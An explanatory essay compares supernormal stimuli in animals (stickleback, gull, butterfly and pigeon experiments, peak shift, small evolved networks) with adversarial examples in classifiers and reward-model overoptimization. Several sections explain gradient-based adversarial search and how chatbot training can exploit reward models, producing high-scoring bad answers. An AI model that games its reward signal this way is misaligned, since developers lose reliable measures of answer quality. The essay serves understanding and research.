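# Adversarial examples and reward-model overoptimization compared with supernormal stimuli in animals

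## What is being compared

Some birds that lay small, pale blue eggs speckled with grey prefer to sit on a giant plaster egg that is bright blue with black polka dots. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett recounts in *Supernormal Stimuli* that the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen found this in the 1930s. He coined the term "supernormal stimuli" for such objects.

Chatbot developers use a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a single quality score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for weak points in three leading reward models. They found high-scoring answers that had no punctuation and others that had random text in the middle.

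A bird's nervous system and a reward model both turn an input into a strength of response, so both can be called "recognition systems". Both can respond to a poor example as strongly as they should respond only to a good one. Image classifiers, the networks that sort pictures into categories, have a similar weakness. Some machine-learning researchers have made the link to animals and people. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) moved from doctored images that fool classifiers to a warning about "superstimuli" aimed at people. Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on how each system works.

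### Releasers and supernormal stimuli

An instinctive response often depends on very little of what the animal can see. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, reviewed evidence from birds, fish, lizards, cuttlefish and insects. His own experiments were mostly on a fish, the three-spined stickleback. In spring the male turns red on the throat and belly and defends a territory against other males. Tinbergen and his co-workers put two series of models into more than 20 occupied territories. One series, which included some very crude models, was red underneath. The other, which included some realistic ones, had the silver and greenish-black colouring of a male outside the breeding season. The males attacked the red models much more intensely, and the exact shape made little difference. A male that had grown up in isolation and never seen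 another stickleback reacted to the models in the same way.

A releaser is a feature that triggers an instinctive response, such as the stickleback's red belly or the red spot on a herring gull's bill, at which the chicks peck for food. Konrad Lorenz, who introduced the term, used it only for a structure or movement whose sole function is to send a signal to other members of the species. Tinbergen kept to that meaning and used "sign stimulus" for any feature that triggers an innate response. Later usage is looser. *Back to basics*, an article on the history of attachment theory, defines releasers as features of form or behaviour that elicit instinctive behaviour. A comparison with machines needs the looser sense, because the size and colour of an egg are not signals from one bird to another.

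A releaser can be a relation between parts. In the same experiments, models with a red back had much less effect than models with a red belly, so the male was not reacting to red alone. Tinbergen also noted that most responses of this type can occur at almost any intensity, depending on how strong and complete the stimulus is. An experimenter can therefore count attacks, pecks or minutes on the nest and use the count much as an engineer uses a network's score.

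A crude dummy that works as well as a live fish shows only that the animal ignores most of the fish's features, whereas a supernormal stimulus has to work better than the live fish. The usual definition, given in *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation*, is something that elicits a stronger response than the natural stimuli for which the response evolved, though the term also covers learned responses. Barrett reports such a case in sticklebacks, where males ignored a real male and fought a dummy whose underside was a brighter red than that of any natural fish. To show that a stimulus is supernormal, an experimenter has to test the dummy against the real thing, and ideally against the best natural specimen available.

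Natural selection presumably left such a response in place because no stickleback ever met a rival redder than sticklebacks get. A tendency to overreact to such a rival therefore did a male no harm, and selection could not remove it. A recognition system's training range is the set of inputs on which selection, learning or machine training has acted. Outside that range, nothing has ever corrected the response. For an animal, the range covers what its ancestors met and what it has met itself. For an image classifier, it covers the labelled pictures in the training set, and for a reward model, the answers that people compared.

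Along a single dimension such as redness, the natural range is an interval, so it is easy to see when a dummy lies outside it. This is much harder with photographs, because every pixel can have an ordinary value even when no camera would produce the combination.

### From pixels to a confidence

A typical image classifier takes in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. The last layer gives one score for each category on a fixed list. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then converts them into confidences that add up to one:

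$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for category $k$ and $p_k$ is the confidence in it. Suppose the only categories are cat, dog and truck, and a picture gets scores of 5, 3 and 0. The confidences are then about 88%, 12% and 1%. If the cat score rises to 15 while the others stay the same, the confidence in "cat" goes above 99.999%. The score can keep rising even though the confidence can never exceed 100%.

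Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores and keeps only the gaps between them, so scores of −5, −7 and −10 give exactly the same confidences as 5, 3 and 0. A confidence of 88% in "cat" therefore means that "cat" scored higher than the other categories on the list by a certain margin. It doesn't guarantee that the picture looks much like a cat, and the usual classifier has no category for "none of these".

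To train the network, developers run labelled pictures through it and compute a loss for each one, a number that is large when the network's confidence in the right label is low. They work out the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is how much the loss would change if each weight alone went up slightly. They nudge all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this many times.

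The same calculation works with the roles exchanged. Someone can hold the weights fixed and ask how much the score for "cat" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The result is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value. To follow the gradient is to change the picture a little in the direction of that list, compute a new gradient for the changed picture, and step again:

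$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta \, \nabla_x z_k(x)$$

where $x$ is the picture and $\eta$ is a small step size. Each small step raises the score for category $k$, whether or not the picture comes to look any more like a $k$. A well-known shortcut takes one step of equal size in every pixel and uses only the sign of the gradient. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies*, show its most famous product, a panda that a classifier took for a gibbon. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the point that the differentiability of neural networks, without which nobody could train them, is also what an adversary exploits.

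An adversarial example is an input found by searching for one that makes a trained model give a wrong output. The search may start from a real photograph and stay close to it. A fooling image is an adversarial example that means nothing to people but that a classifier still puts in a category with high confidence.

An ethologist cannot compute a gradient for a stickleback, and instead picks a feature that may matter, builds perhaps a few dozen dummies that vary in it, and counts responses. A gradient search on an image model adjusts every pixel at once and finds changes that no person would have thought to try. If the extreme inputs for animals and machines turn out to look very different, part of the difference may come from the search methods, and the recognition systems may be more alike than their extreme inputs suggest.

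### How a reward model learns from pairs

It is hard to say what makes one answer worth a 7 and another a 9. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, people find it easier to pick the better of two answers, and are often more reliable when they do. Reward models are trained on such choices. Each training item consists of a prompt $x$, the answer a person preferred and the answer they rejected.

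The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out how a network learns from them. Developers take a language model and add a small final layer that gives one number, $R(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. They then need a rule that connects such numbers with human choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength $p$, always positive, and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. If $p = e^{R}$, then $R$ can be any number at all, and the probability becomes

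$$P(\text{preferred beats rejected}) = \sigma\big(R(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - R(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is softmax again with two entries, except that two answers to one prompt now compete where before the categories competed for one picture. Training lowers the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - R(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

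*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for reward models that learn from pairs of answers. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same, 0.13 when the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, and 0.007 when it is 5 points ahead. When the preferred answer is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the loss, and neither does adding a different constant for each prompt. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single reward score as the probability that an answer is correct. The loss also sets no target for the scores, because it keeps falling as the gap between them widens and never reaches zero.

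More important for the comparison with animals, the loss does not include answers that the judges never saw. The reward model scores those answers using weights fitted only to the pairs the judges did see. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the reward as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". Neither the data nor the formula limits how high unseen answers can score, so a bad answer of an unfamiliar kind could score above every good answer in the training set.

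The Bradley–Terry loss allows for supernormal answers but does not imply that they exist. The reward model uses the same weights to score every answer, so an answer that resembles the rejected ones will tend to score low even if no judge ever saw it. Developers also usually train on the pairs only once to avoid overfitting, which limits how far the gaps between preferred and rejected answers' scores grow. Only experiments can show whether a given reward model has a supernormal answer.

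Finding such an answer doesn't require an attacker, because training a chatbot to get higher scores is itself a search for whatever the reward model scores highly.

### A weak and a strong version of the claim

The claim that these animals and machines have something in common can mean two different things.

The weak version of the comparison is that all these systems err outside their training range, a familiar idea in machine learning. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) mentions one explanation of adversarial examples, that they push an input off the "manifold" of natural inputs, the thin region that real pictures occupy among all possible arrangements of pixels. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) quotes Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who compared the networks these examples fool to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally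 occurring data". Bukharin and colleagues trace the failures of reward models to their training data, a limited set of human judgements that cannot cover everything a chatbot might write.

Two kinds of result would count against the weak version. One is a recognition system whose response reliably drops when the input leaves the training range. The other is a gross error on an input well inside the range, because leaving the range cannot have caused it. The second is a real possibility. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) stresses that people can find adversarial examples for arbitrary images, including ordinary ones. It is unclear whether an ordinary photograph with changes too small to see is still inside the training range. Testing the weak version requires a way to decide this that does not depend on whether the classifier got the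 picture wrong. Otherwise every error would be taken as proof that the input was out of range, and no result could count against the claim.

Even if true, the weak version may not be very informative, because we would expect any system, evolved or trained, to make some errors on things it had never encountered. It also doesn't predict what kind of errors the system will make. A bird might just as easily ignore an unfamiliar egg as respond to it too strongly.

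The strong version predicts that the response grows as a feature is exaggerated, because of one mechanism common to animals and machines. Psychologists use the term generalization gradient for the curve that shows how the strength of response changes as one feature, such as the redness of a belly, varies and everything else stays fixed. The strong version requires this curve to keep rising for some distance past the last natural value, and to do so for the same reason in a fish, a classifier and a reward model. The curve need not rise forever, so a bird that ignores an extremely large egg is not a counterexample.

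Responses that peak at the natural value and fall on both sides would count against the strong version. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. They expected the calls to act as a supernormal stimulus and make the parents bring more food. The parents did not bring more, and the males fed their young less often. On its own, this is only weak evidence against the strong version, because a cuckoo's call may differ from a swallow chick's in ways other than intensity. Testing the claim requires stimuli that vary in several steps along one dimension.

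An extreme response to an input that exaggerates no relevant feature would also count against the comparison. The plaster egg is recognisably an egg, but larger and bluer, with bolder spots. It is much less clear which feature, if any, is exaggerated in an answer with random text in the middle. If the highest scores in machines mostly go to inputs like that answer, the plaster egg is a poor guide to them.

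Finally, even if the curves match, the causes might differ. The cause of adversarial examples is unsettled even in classifiers. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is no consensus on the basic mechanism. They and Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, favour superposition as the explanation: a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. If that is the main cause in classifiers, the strong version holds only if something similar happens in sticklebacks.

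## Gulls, butterflies and pigeons: how exaggerated signals win in animals

### The red rod

Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on the lower half of the parent's yellow bill, which makes the parent bring up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published a study of what makes the chicks peck, in which they counted pecks at dummy heads and bills. Their most famous dummy was a long, thin, red rod with three white bands near the tip. It looked nothing like a gull, yet chicks pecked at it more often than at a parent's bill. An extremely long, thin model of the bill also drew more pecks than one of normal shape. Hailman noted this result in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, when he built a similar model to test a related species.

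Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod suits the angle from which a newly hatched chick, crouching in the nest, first sees its parent's bill. Later experiments gave this idea little support. In those experiments, chicks chose food items that shared the rod's redness, thinness or white stripes, so part of the rod's appeal may come from the chicks' food preferences, but the results didn't rule out other explanations.

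The rod is a supernormal stimulus by the usual definition, because it drew a stronger response than the real thing, but it is harder to say what it exaggerates. It is red all over instead of in one patch, it is thinner than a bill, and its white bands give it sharper contrast. All of these features changed at once, so the result doesn't show how the response varies with any one of them. Even colour is hard to treat as a single feature. Delius and Thompson, in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, found that the chicks' colour preferences depend on brightness, so a "redder" dummy may draw a stronger or weaker response partly because it is lighter or darker.

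### What survived of the red spot

Most textbooks describe an earlier gull experiment, from 1947. Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard heads with yellow bills, each with a patch that varied in colour and position. The chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, and Tinbergen published that result in a Dutch magazine in 1948. He later attributed it to his mistake of presenting the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted his figures to allow for this.

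Tinbergen's account of the experiment became simpler as he retold it. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, where Tinbergen had worked, compared a surviving summary of the original data with the later publications. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, reproduces the abstract of the resulting essay, which reports sizeable discrepancies about when and how Tinbergen did the experiment and about its results. Each revision was small, but together they made a large change, ten Cate said in a news report reposted on *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*.

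His students then suggested repeating the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues made replicas of the cardboard heads and ran the experiment twice. They first copied what Tinbergen had actually done, showing the red-patched model more often than the others, and again red was not the favourite. They then showed every model equally often, as Tinbergen later claimed to have done but never did. This time red came first, and the order of the other models stayed the same. Seeing the red-patched model more often had made the chicks lose interest in it disproportionately, which is the bias Tinbergen suspected.

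So his guess about the cause was right, and his corrected figures matched the new ones reasonably well. But he had reported the corrected figures as if he had observed them. *Taking science on faith* (2009) quotes the news story in *Nature*, headlined "Classical behavioural studies flawed", which likened the experiment to an anecdote that grew with each retelling. The comparison is fair as a criticism of his reporting, but the preference for red held up.

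Some teaching material still makes a stronger claim, which did not hold up. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* states that the red dot was necessary for the chicks to peck. The dot can't have been necessary if chicks pecked even more at a black patch in 1947. The more modest finding is that a red patch is the best of the patches tested when each gets equal exposure.

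Red is also the natural colour of the patch, so the replication supports the idea that the patch is a releaser but provides no evidence about the rod or about whether exaggeration works.

### A faster flicker

Better evidence on exaggeration comes from the silver-washed fritillary, a butterfly that the German ethologist Dietrich Magnus studied in the 1950s. In the courtship flight he described, the male swoops below a flying female and darts up in front of her. *silver washed fritillary courtship behaviour* (2020) explains that this brushes her antennae with scent glands on his forewings. To spot her in the first place, he relies on the look of her moving wings.

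Magnus imitated the wings with a rotating cylinder, about the size of a butterfly, with horizontal brown stripes. According to Barrett, it aroused males more than a live female did. As the cylinder turns, the male sees dark and light bands alternate, much as they do when a wing opens and closes. The experimenter can turn the cylinder at any speed, and in work published in 1958 Magnus found that males preferred a flicker faster than any female produces. The attraction kept increasing up to the flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which the eye can no longer separate the flashes.

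Unlike the gull's rod, the cylinder changes one quantity in steps while the rest of the dummy stays the same. The resulting generalization gradient keeps rising past the highest natural value, as the strong version of the comparison requires. It ends only because the eye can't transmit a faster flicker to the brain. Perhaps the male has no preferred rate and responds more strongly the more often the light changes, a rule that would do him no harm among real butterflies.

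### Pigeons that preferred a colour they had never been paid for

Nobody knows everything that a fritillary's ancestors met, so its training range is partly guesswork. In a laboratory, the experimenter can choose the range, as H. M. Hanson did in 1959 with pigeons that pecked a lit disc, called a key, for food.

Staddon's textbook chapter *Stimulus Control and Performance* describes the basic design of Hanson's experiment. Some pigeons got food at irregular intervals for pecking a key when it was green (550 nanometres), but got nothing for pecking when it was a slightly yellower green (570 nm). Other pigeons were trained with only the rewarded green. Hanson then showed the birds a range of wavelengths and recorded how often they pecked at each.

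The pigeons trained on 550 nm alone pecked most at 550 nm. Those that had also learned to ignore 570 nm pecked most at about 540 nm, a colour that had never brought them food. This shift of the strongest response past the rewarded colour, away from the unrewarded one, is called peak shift. These birds also pecked more at their peak colour than the first group did at 550 nm.

Hanson used different unrewarded wavelengths with different groups of birds. Ghirlanda and Enquist reproduce the four resulting curves in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*. The closer the unrewarded colour was to 550 nm, the further the peak moved from 550 nm.

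Stevenson (1966), in *Stimulus generalization*, found the effect in another 24 pigeons, for which 550 nm was rewarded and 574 nm was not. Birds tested around 550 nm pecked most at 538 and 544 nm. Birds tested around 574 nm pecked least at 586 nm, so the low point had also shifted, in the opposite direction from the peak.

### Subtracting one bell curve from another

The American psychologist Kenneth Spence had published an explanation in 1937, more than twenty years before Hanson's experiment. He proposed that reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and falls off on both sides in a bell-shaped curve. Non-reward creates a similar tendency not to respond, centred on the unrewarded stimulus. How strongly the animal responds to any stimulus depends on the first tendency minus the second.

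For Hanson's colours, with $\lambda$ for the wavelength in nanometres, this gives

$$r(\lambda) = E\, e^{-(\lambda-550)^2/2w^2} \;-\; I\, e^{-(\lambda-570)^2/2w^2}$$

where $E$ and $I$ are the heights of the excitatory and inhibitory curves and $w$ is their width. To see where the peak falls, take some invented but convenient values. Let $E$ be 100 and $w$ be 20 nm. A pigeon that has learned the task no longer pecks at 570 nm, so inhibition there must cancel the excitation that spreads from 550 nm. That excitation is $100 \times e^{-1/2}$, or 60.7, and this fixes $I$.

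| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 32.5 | 2.7 | 29.8 |
| 535 | 75.5 | 13.1 | 62.4 |
| 543 | 94.1 | 24.4 | 69.7 |
| 550 | 100.0 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
| 560 | 88.2 | 53.5 | 34.7 |
| 570 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 0.0 |

The peak has moved to 543 nm. To find it exactly, set the slope of the difference to zero. If the peak lies $d$ nanometres below 550, the condition simplifies to

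$$\frac{d}{20+d} = e^{-(1+d/20)}$$

and the solution is $d \approx 7.0$.

The shift occurs because the excitatory curve peaks at 550 nm and is therefore almost flat there, while the inhibitory curve is steep. Moving from 550 to 549 nm reduces excitation by about 0.1 units and inhibition by about 1.8 units, so the total rises. Further steps continue to raise the total until each one reduces excitation as much as inhibition.

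The same calculation reproduces the pattern across Hanson's groups. If the unrewarded colour is at 560 nm, and inhibition is again just strong enough to stop pecking there, the peak moves to 537 nm. If the unrewarded colour is at 590 nm, the peak moves by less than 1 nm. The difference curve is also lowest beyond the unrewarded colour, as Stevenson found.

Spence's account also implies that the shift requires asymmetric training. Hanson's 1961 follow-up used unrewarded colours on both sides of the rewarded one. If both are equally far from the rewarded colour and inhibit responses equally, the slopes of their inhibition gradients cancel at that colour, and the account predicts no shift.

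The subtraction wrongly predicts that birds peck less after training with 570 nm. The highest value in the table is 69.7, well below the 100 that a bird would reach if it had never seen 570 nm. In the subtraction, 543 nm beats 550 nm only because the training has weakened the response to 550 nm. Hanson's birds actually pecked more after that training.

*Stimulus Control and Performance* attributes the extra pecking to competition for time. A pigeon in a test box also does other things, such as pacing and turning. Once it stops pecking at the unrewarded colour, it can do those things while that colour is on. It then has less need to do them when the rewarded colour comes on, which leaves more time for pecking. An experiment with rats supports the idea. The rats pressed a lever for food during two alternating signals until the experimenters stopped the food during one of them. Lever-pressing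 during the other signal rose substantially if the rats had a running wheel, but only a little if they had none. The textbook models this competition with a pair of equations, which again give one bell curve minus another, but scaled up so that the new peak can be higher than the old one.

### Brighter is not like greener

The pigeons' preferred wavelength shifted by about 10 nm, and their responses fell on both sides of it, whereas the butterflies' response kept rising until the stimulus reached the limit of what their eyes could detect. Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist, researchers at Stockholm University, attributed the difference to how the stimuli affect the sense organs. Some changes in a stimulus, such as making a light brighter, make the receptors more active. Others, such as changing a light's wavelength, make some receptors more active and others less, while total activity stays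 about the same.

Their model describes a stimulus as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the activity of each receptor. The overlap of two stimuli is the sum of the products of their entries:

$$a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i$$

If an animal has learned or inherited a strong response to $s^+$ and a weak one to $s^-$, the model ranks any new stimulus $s$ by how much more it overlaps with the first than with the second:

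$$d(s) = s \cdot s^+ - s \cdot s^-$$

A simple example is an eye with two receptors, one driven by a lamp and the other by the unchanging background. A dim, unrewarded lamp produces responses of (0.2, 0.5), and a brighter, rewarded lamp produces (0.6, 0.5). The index $d$ is 0.08 for the dim lamp and 0.24 for the rewarded one. An even brighter lamp, at (0.9, 0.5), has an index of 0.36. The index keeps rising with brightness until the receptor reaches its maximum response. If the dim lamp is rewarded instead, the pattern reverses and even dimmer lamps have the highest index.

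The two receptors could also be sensitive to different colours, with the rewarded colour giving (0.8, 0.6). Another colour that stimulates the eye equally strongly might give (0.6, 0.8). Its overlap with the rewarded colour is 0.96, compared with 1 for the rewarded colour itself. No equally intense colour overlaps more, so with reward alone the peak stays at the rewarded colour. But if (0.6, 0.8) becomes the unrewarded colour, the rewarded colour's index is 0.04, while a colour on the side away from the unrewarded one, at (0.96, 0.28), gets 0.136. The model therefore produces peak shift without assuming any bell curves. When Ghirlanda and Enquist simulated 50 receptors spread along a dimension, the index fell again for stimuli far from both training stimuli, because those stimuli activate other receptors.

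The clearest test of whether more intense signals are more effective used rats and noise. One group was rewarded for responding to a noise of 87 decibels but not to one of 78, and another group had the opposite training. Ghirlanda and Enquist show that in both groups, responses increased from the unrewarded noise towards the rewarded one, whether the rewarded noise was louder or quieter. Whether a more intense signal is more effective therefore depends on the discrimination the animal was trained to make.

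Innate responses can follow the same pattern. Tinbergen showed male grayling butterflies dummy females in several shades of grey, and the darker the dummy, the more often the males pursued it. Spence's bell curves cannot easily explain results like these, because each curve falls off on both sides and combining them cannot produce a response that keeps rising.

The overlap model also has failures, which its authors list. Pigeons trained on a line at one angle respond less and less as the line tilts, and their responses form a bell-shaped curve. The model can't reproduce this curve from raw receptor activity, because lines at different angles overlap only in the same small area where they cross. The model also predicts that only the final response to the training stimuli matters, but training order can matter too. For example, an animal that first learns that a light means food, and then gets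 the light and a tone together, responds less to the tone alone than an animal that got both from the start.

The model's success also does not show what happens in the brain. Ghirlanda (2002), in *Intensity generalisation*, concluded that several simple models, including small artificial neural networks, can account for much of the data on intensity and other dimensions, provided that they represent the stimuli realistically.

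In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. They found the same two shapes of generalization gradient across these groups, for both learned and inherited responses. When stimuli differ only in how a constant amount of stimulation is arranged, the response peaks close to the familiar stimuli and is not much stronger there than to the familiar stimuli themselves. When they differ in intensity, some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than the familiar ones. The review found no difference in principle between what psychologists call peak shift and what ethologists call supernormal stimulation.

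This is good evidence for a common pattern among animals, but it limits the strong version of the comparison. A response that "grows as a feature is exaggerated" may grow a lot or hardly at all, depending on the feature. The butterfly's flicker behaves like an intensity, so a classifier or reward model would have to be compared with it along a similar dimension. If a machine's response climbed steeply when its input was merely rearranged, it would be unlike the pigeons' response to colours.

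### When selection pushes from one side

If learned and inherited preferences follow the same rules, natural selection could have the same effect as Hanson's unrewarded colour. John Staddon made this argument long before the review, in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (1975). He proposed that supernormal preferences arise where selection acts against responses to stimuli on one side of the natural stimulus but not on the other.

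Suppose a bird must sit on its eggs and not on the pebbles around its nest, nearly all of which are smaller than an egg. Birds that accept small objects waste time on pebbles, so selection favours a weaker response to small things. Nothing near the nest is egg-shaped and twice the size of an egg, so selection does not act against a bird that would prefer such an object. A preference for objects a little larger than a real egg is then safest, because it carries the lowest risk of accepting a pebble.

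One-sided selection predicts that animals will err away from whatever their ancestors had to avoid. The observation that no animal ever met the exaggerated dummy is not enough to predict the direction of the error. The preference for exaggeration should be weaker or absent where mistakes in both directions are harmful.

Zebra finches show the directional effect in a case where the thing to avoid is known. They learn what each sex looks like from their parents early in life. In work that Ghirlanda and Enquist cite, young males preferred a beak colour shifted from their mother's in the direction away from their father's.

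Inherited preferences are harder to check, because researchers have to work out what the unrewarded stimulus was. In a 1937 experiment, ringed plovers preferred a dummy egg with black speckles on white to their own eggs, which have dark brown speckles on light brown. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that the unrewarded stimulus was the brownish-grey sand of the nest. An egg with darker speckles and a lighter background differs more from sand than a real egg does, so it should be more attractive. But the experiment used only one kind of dummy, and they call their interpretation provisional. A proper test would add a plain sand-coloured egg, which should attract the birds less than a real egg, and an egg with light speckles on a dark background, which should attract them even less.

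A similar explanation for the fritillary's preference requires something in the woods that flickers more slowly than a female's wings and is not worth chasing, perhaps a falling leaf. Such candidates are easy to think of once the direction of the preference is known, so the argument is strongest when someone first names the thing to be avoided and then predicts which dummy the animal will prefer.

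## Small neural networks that preferred exaggerated signals

The experimenter chooses every example used to train an artificial network, so nobody has to guess what the network learned to avoid. Biologists began using such networks to study exaggerated signals about two decades before the term "adversarial example" appeared. Magnus Enquist, who later developed the overlap model with Ghirlanda, and Anthony Arak wanted to explain why the males of many species have ornaments, such as very long tails, that seem to harm their chances of survival. The leading theories held that a female benefits from choosing such a male, either because her sons may inherit his attractive tail or because the tail may show that he is strong enough to survive despite it. Enquist and Arak (1993) proposed a simpler cause in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*. They argued that any mechanism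 for recognizing signals inevitably has biases, and that these biases may be enough to push male traits to extremes.

### A bird drawn on 36 cells

Their network modeled a female bird's visual system. Kamo (2000) describes its design in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*. It had a retina of 6 by 6 cells, each connected to all 10 hidden units, which fed into one output unit, for a total of 370 connections. Each unit added up its weighted inputs, and the larger the sum, the more likely it was to respond. If the output unit responded, the female accepted the male.

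Each male was a crude picture made of filled cells on the retina. Males of the female's own species had tails two cells long, and males of another species had tails one cell long. The network had to accept the long-tailed males and reject both the short-tailed ones and some random patterns. Enquist and Arak trained it with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection by copying a network with small random changes to its weights and keeping the versions that classify better.

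They then showed the trained network birds it had never seen. It responded more strongly to longer tails, so a bird with a three-cell tail drew a stronger response than a male of the right species. They also let the signal evolve. In each generation, the program compared the current signal with a mutated copy and kept the one that drew the stronger response from the networks. Tails grew longer even when this threatened the male's survival, according to *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* (1993), a report on the work in the magazine Down To Earth.

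### Equally good recognizers with different preferences

In a companion paper the same year, Arak and Enquist trained networks of this kind to tell apart flowers with petals of different lengths, and again found a bias. They also gave a general argument for expecting such a bias. Many different mechanisms can recognize the familiar signals equally well but respond differently to other signals. Whichever mechanism an animal has, some new signal will draw a stronger response than any familiar one.

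In a made-up example, signals differ only in tail length and brightness, each ranging from 0 to 1, and a network accepts a signal when its score is above zero. Network A's score is 10 × length + 5 × brightness − 6, and Network B's is 10 × length − 5 × brightness − 2.

| Signal | Length | Brightness | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own species | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Other species | 0.2 | 0.4 | −2 | −2 |
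| Longer tail | 1.0 | 0.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Brighter | 0.6 | 1.0 | 5 | −1 |
| Duller | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0 | 4 |

Both networks classify the two species perfectly, and no test on those two signals could distinguish the networks. Both also score longer tails higher, because tail length separated the species in training. Their scores respond differently to brightness, which never varied in training. Arak and Enquist called such untested tendencies "hidden preferences".

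Only the longer tail resembles the exaggerated stimuli in the gull and butterfly experiments. Whether a female prefers bright or dull males depends on which network she happens to have. An attacker who knew the weights could exploit either preference, but only the preference for longer tails is predictable from the training examples.

In a network that just adds up its inputs, the highest score always lies at the edge of the permitted range, so some new signal scores higher than the familiar one unless the familiar one is already there. Hidden units allow the response to rise and then fall again, so the highest score can lie inside the range. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a network with hidden units is biased towards longer tails.

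### A failed replication

In 1995 the Oxford zoologists Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford published a reply to this research. They argued that very simple networks can't demonstrate general principles of perception, because they may not behave like animals' recognition systems in important ways. In particular, the networks' responses to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses. Dawkins and Guilford made a similar objection to a later claim that networks naturally prefer symmetrical patterns. The preference might be an artefact of the modellers' setup, and real animals probably use some other computation to recognize objects from different angles. Dawkins and Guilford were criticizing one-dimensional models with few units and connections, and wanted more people to recognize the limitations of these models. They thought that more sophisticated networks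 capture known properties of real visual systems and are very useful for understanding perception.

Their doubt about peak shift gained support when Kamo, working with Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa, tried to repeat the 1993 result. The team used the same network design and the same birds, shifted and rotated on the retina. In each generation, they showed each of 20 networks 50 images of the right species, 50 of the wrong one, and 50 drawn from a fixed set of 20 random patterns. A network gained a point for accepting the right species and lost a point for accepting anything else. The team then copied each of the ten best networks twice, randomly changing about a tenth of the weights. They ran this for 10,000 generations.

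The final networks accepted the two-cell tail 98.1% of the time and the one-cell tail 2.6% of the time. They also often accepted a three-cell tail, but statistically significantly less often than the two-cell tail. To look for a smaller shift in the preferred length, the team used grey cells to make tails of intermediate length. The response still peaked at exactly two cells.

Kamo could only guess at why the results differed, because Enquist and Arak had not described their training in detail. They may have stopped training too early, or used a weaker form of selection. The results also depended on the random patterns. Kamo's had five to eight filled cells, a range he chose so that the networks could not tell birds from other patterns by size alone. When he used random patterns with only two filled cells, the networks accepted a bird with oversized wings nearly as often as the right species,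 but they still accepted no image more often. We would expect the near tie from Staddon's argument about one-sided selection, because learning to reject tiny patterns does not teach a network to reject large ones.

Kamo suggested that training had produced one bell curve of acceptance and another of rejection, as in Spence's account. But subtracting the rejection curve from the acceptance curve leaves the peak almost in place only when the two training stimuli are far apart. Tails that differed in length by one cell may have been far enough apart, but this is a guess, and Kamo did not measure it.

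The failed replication is good evidence that a preference for longer tails is not inevitable. Kamo went further and called the original result "completely wrong", which is hard to justify because he did not know how the original networks were trained. His result also does not refute Arak and Enquist's broader argument. He tested only a handful of new patterns, out of nearly 69 billion black-and-white images that a retina of 36 cells can show. He did not search for unusual arrangements of cells that might have drawn a stronger response than the two-cell tail.

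### Symmetry that came from right angles

Enquist and Arak's 1994 model of symmetry had a larger retina of 7 by 7 cells, each with receptors for red, green and blue, and these 147 receptors fed 15 hidden units. The network had to distinguish a signal, a pattern of 5 by 5 coloured squares, from a white, a black and a random pattern, with the patterns shown in any position or orientation on the retina. The networks and signals evolved alternately. The signals became brightly coloured and markedly symmetrical, which Enquist and Arak attributed to the need to recognize an object from any angle.

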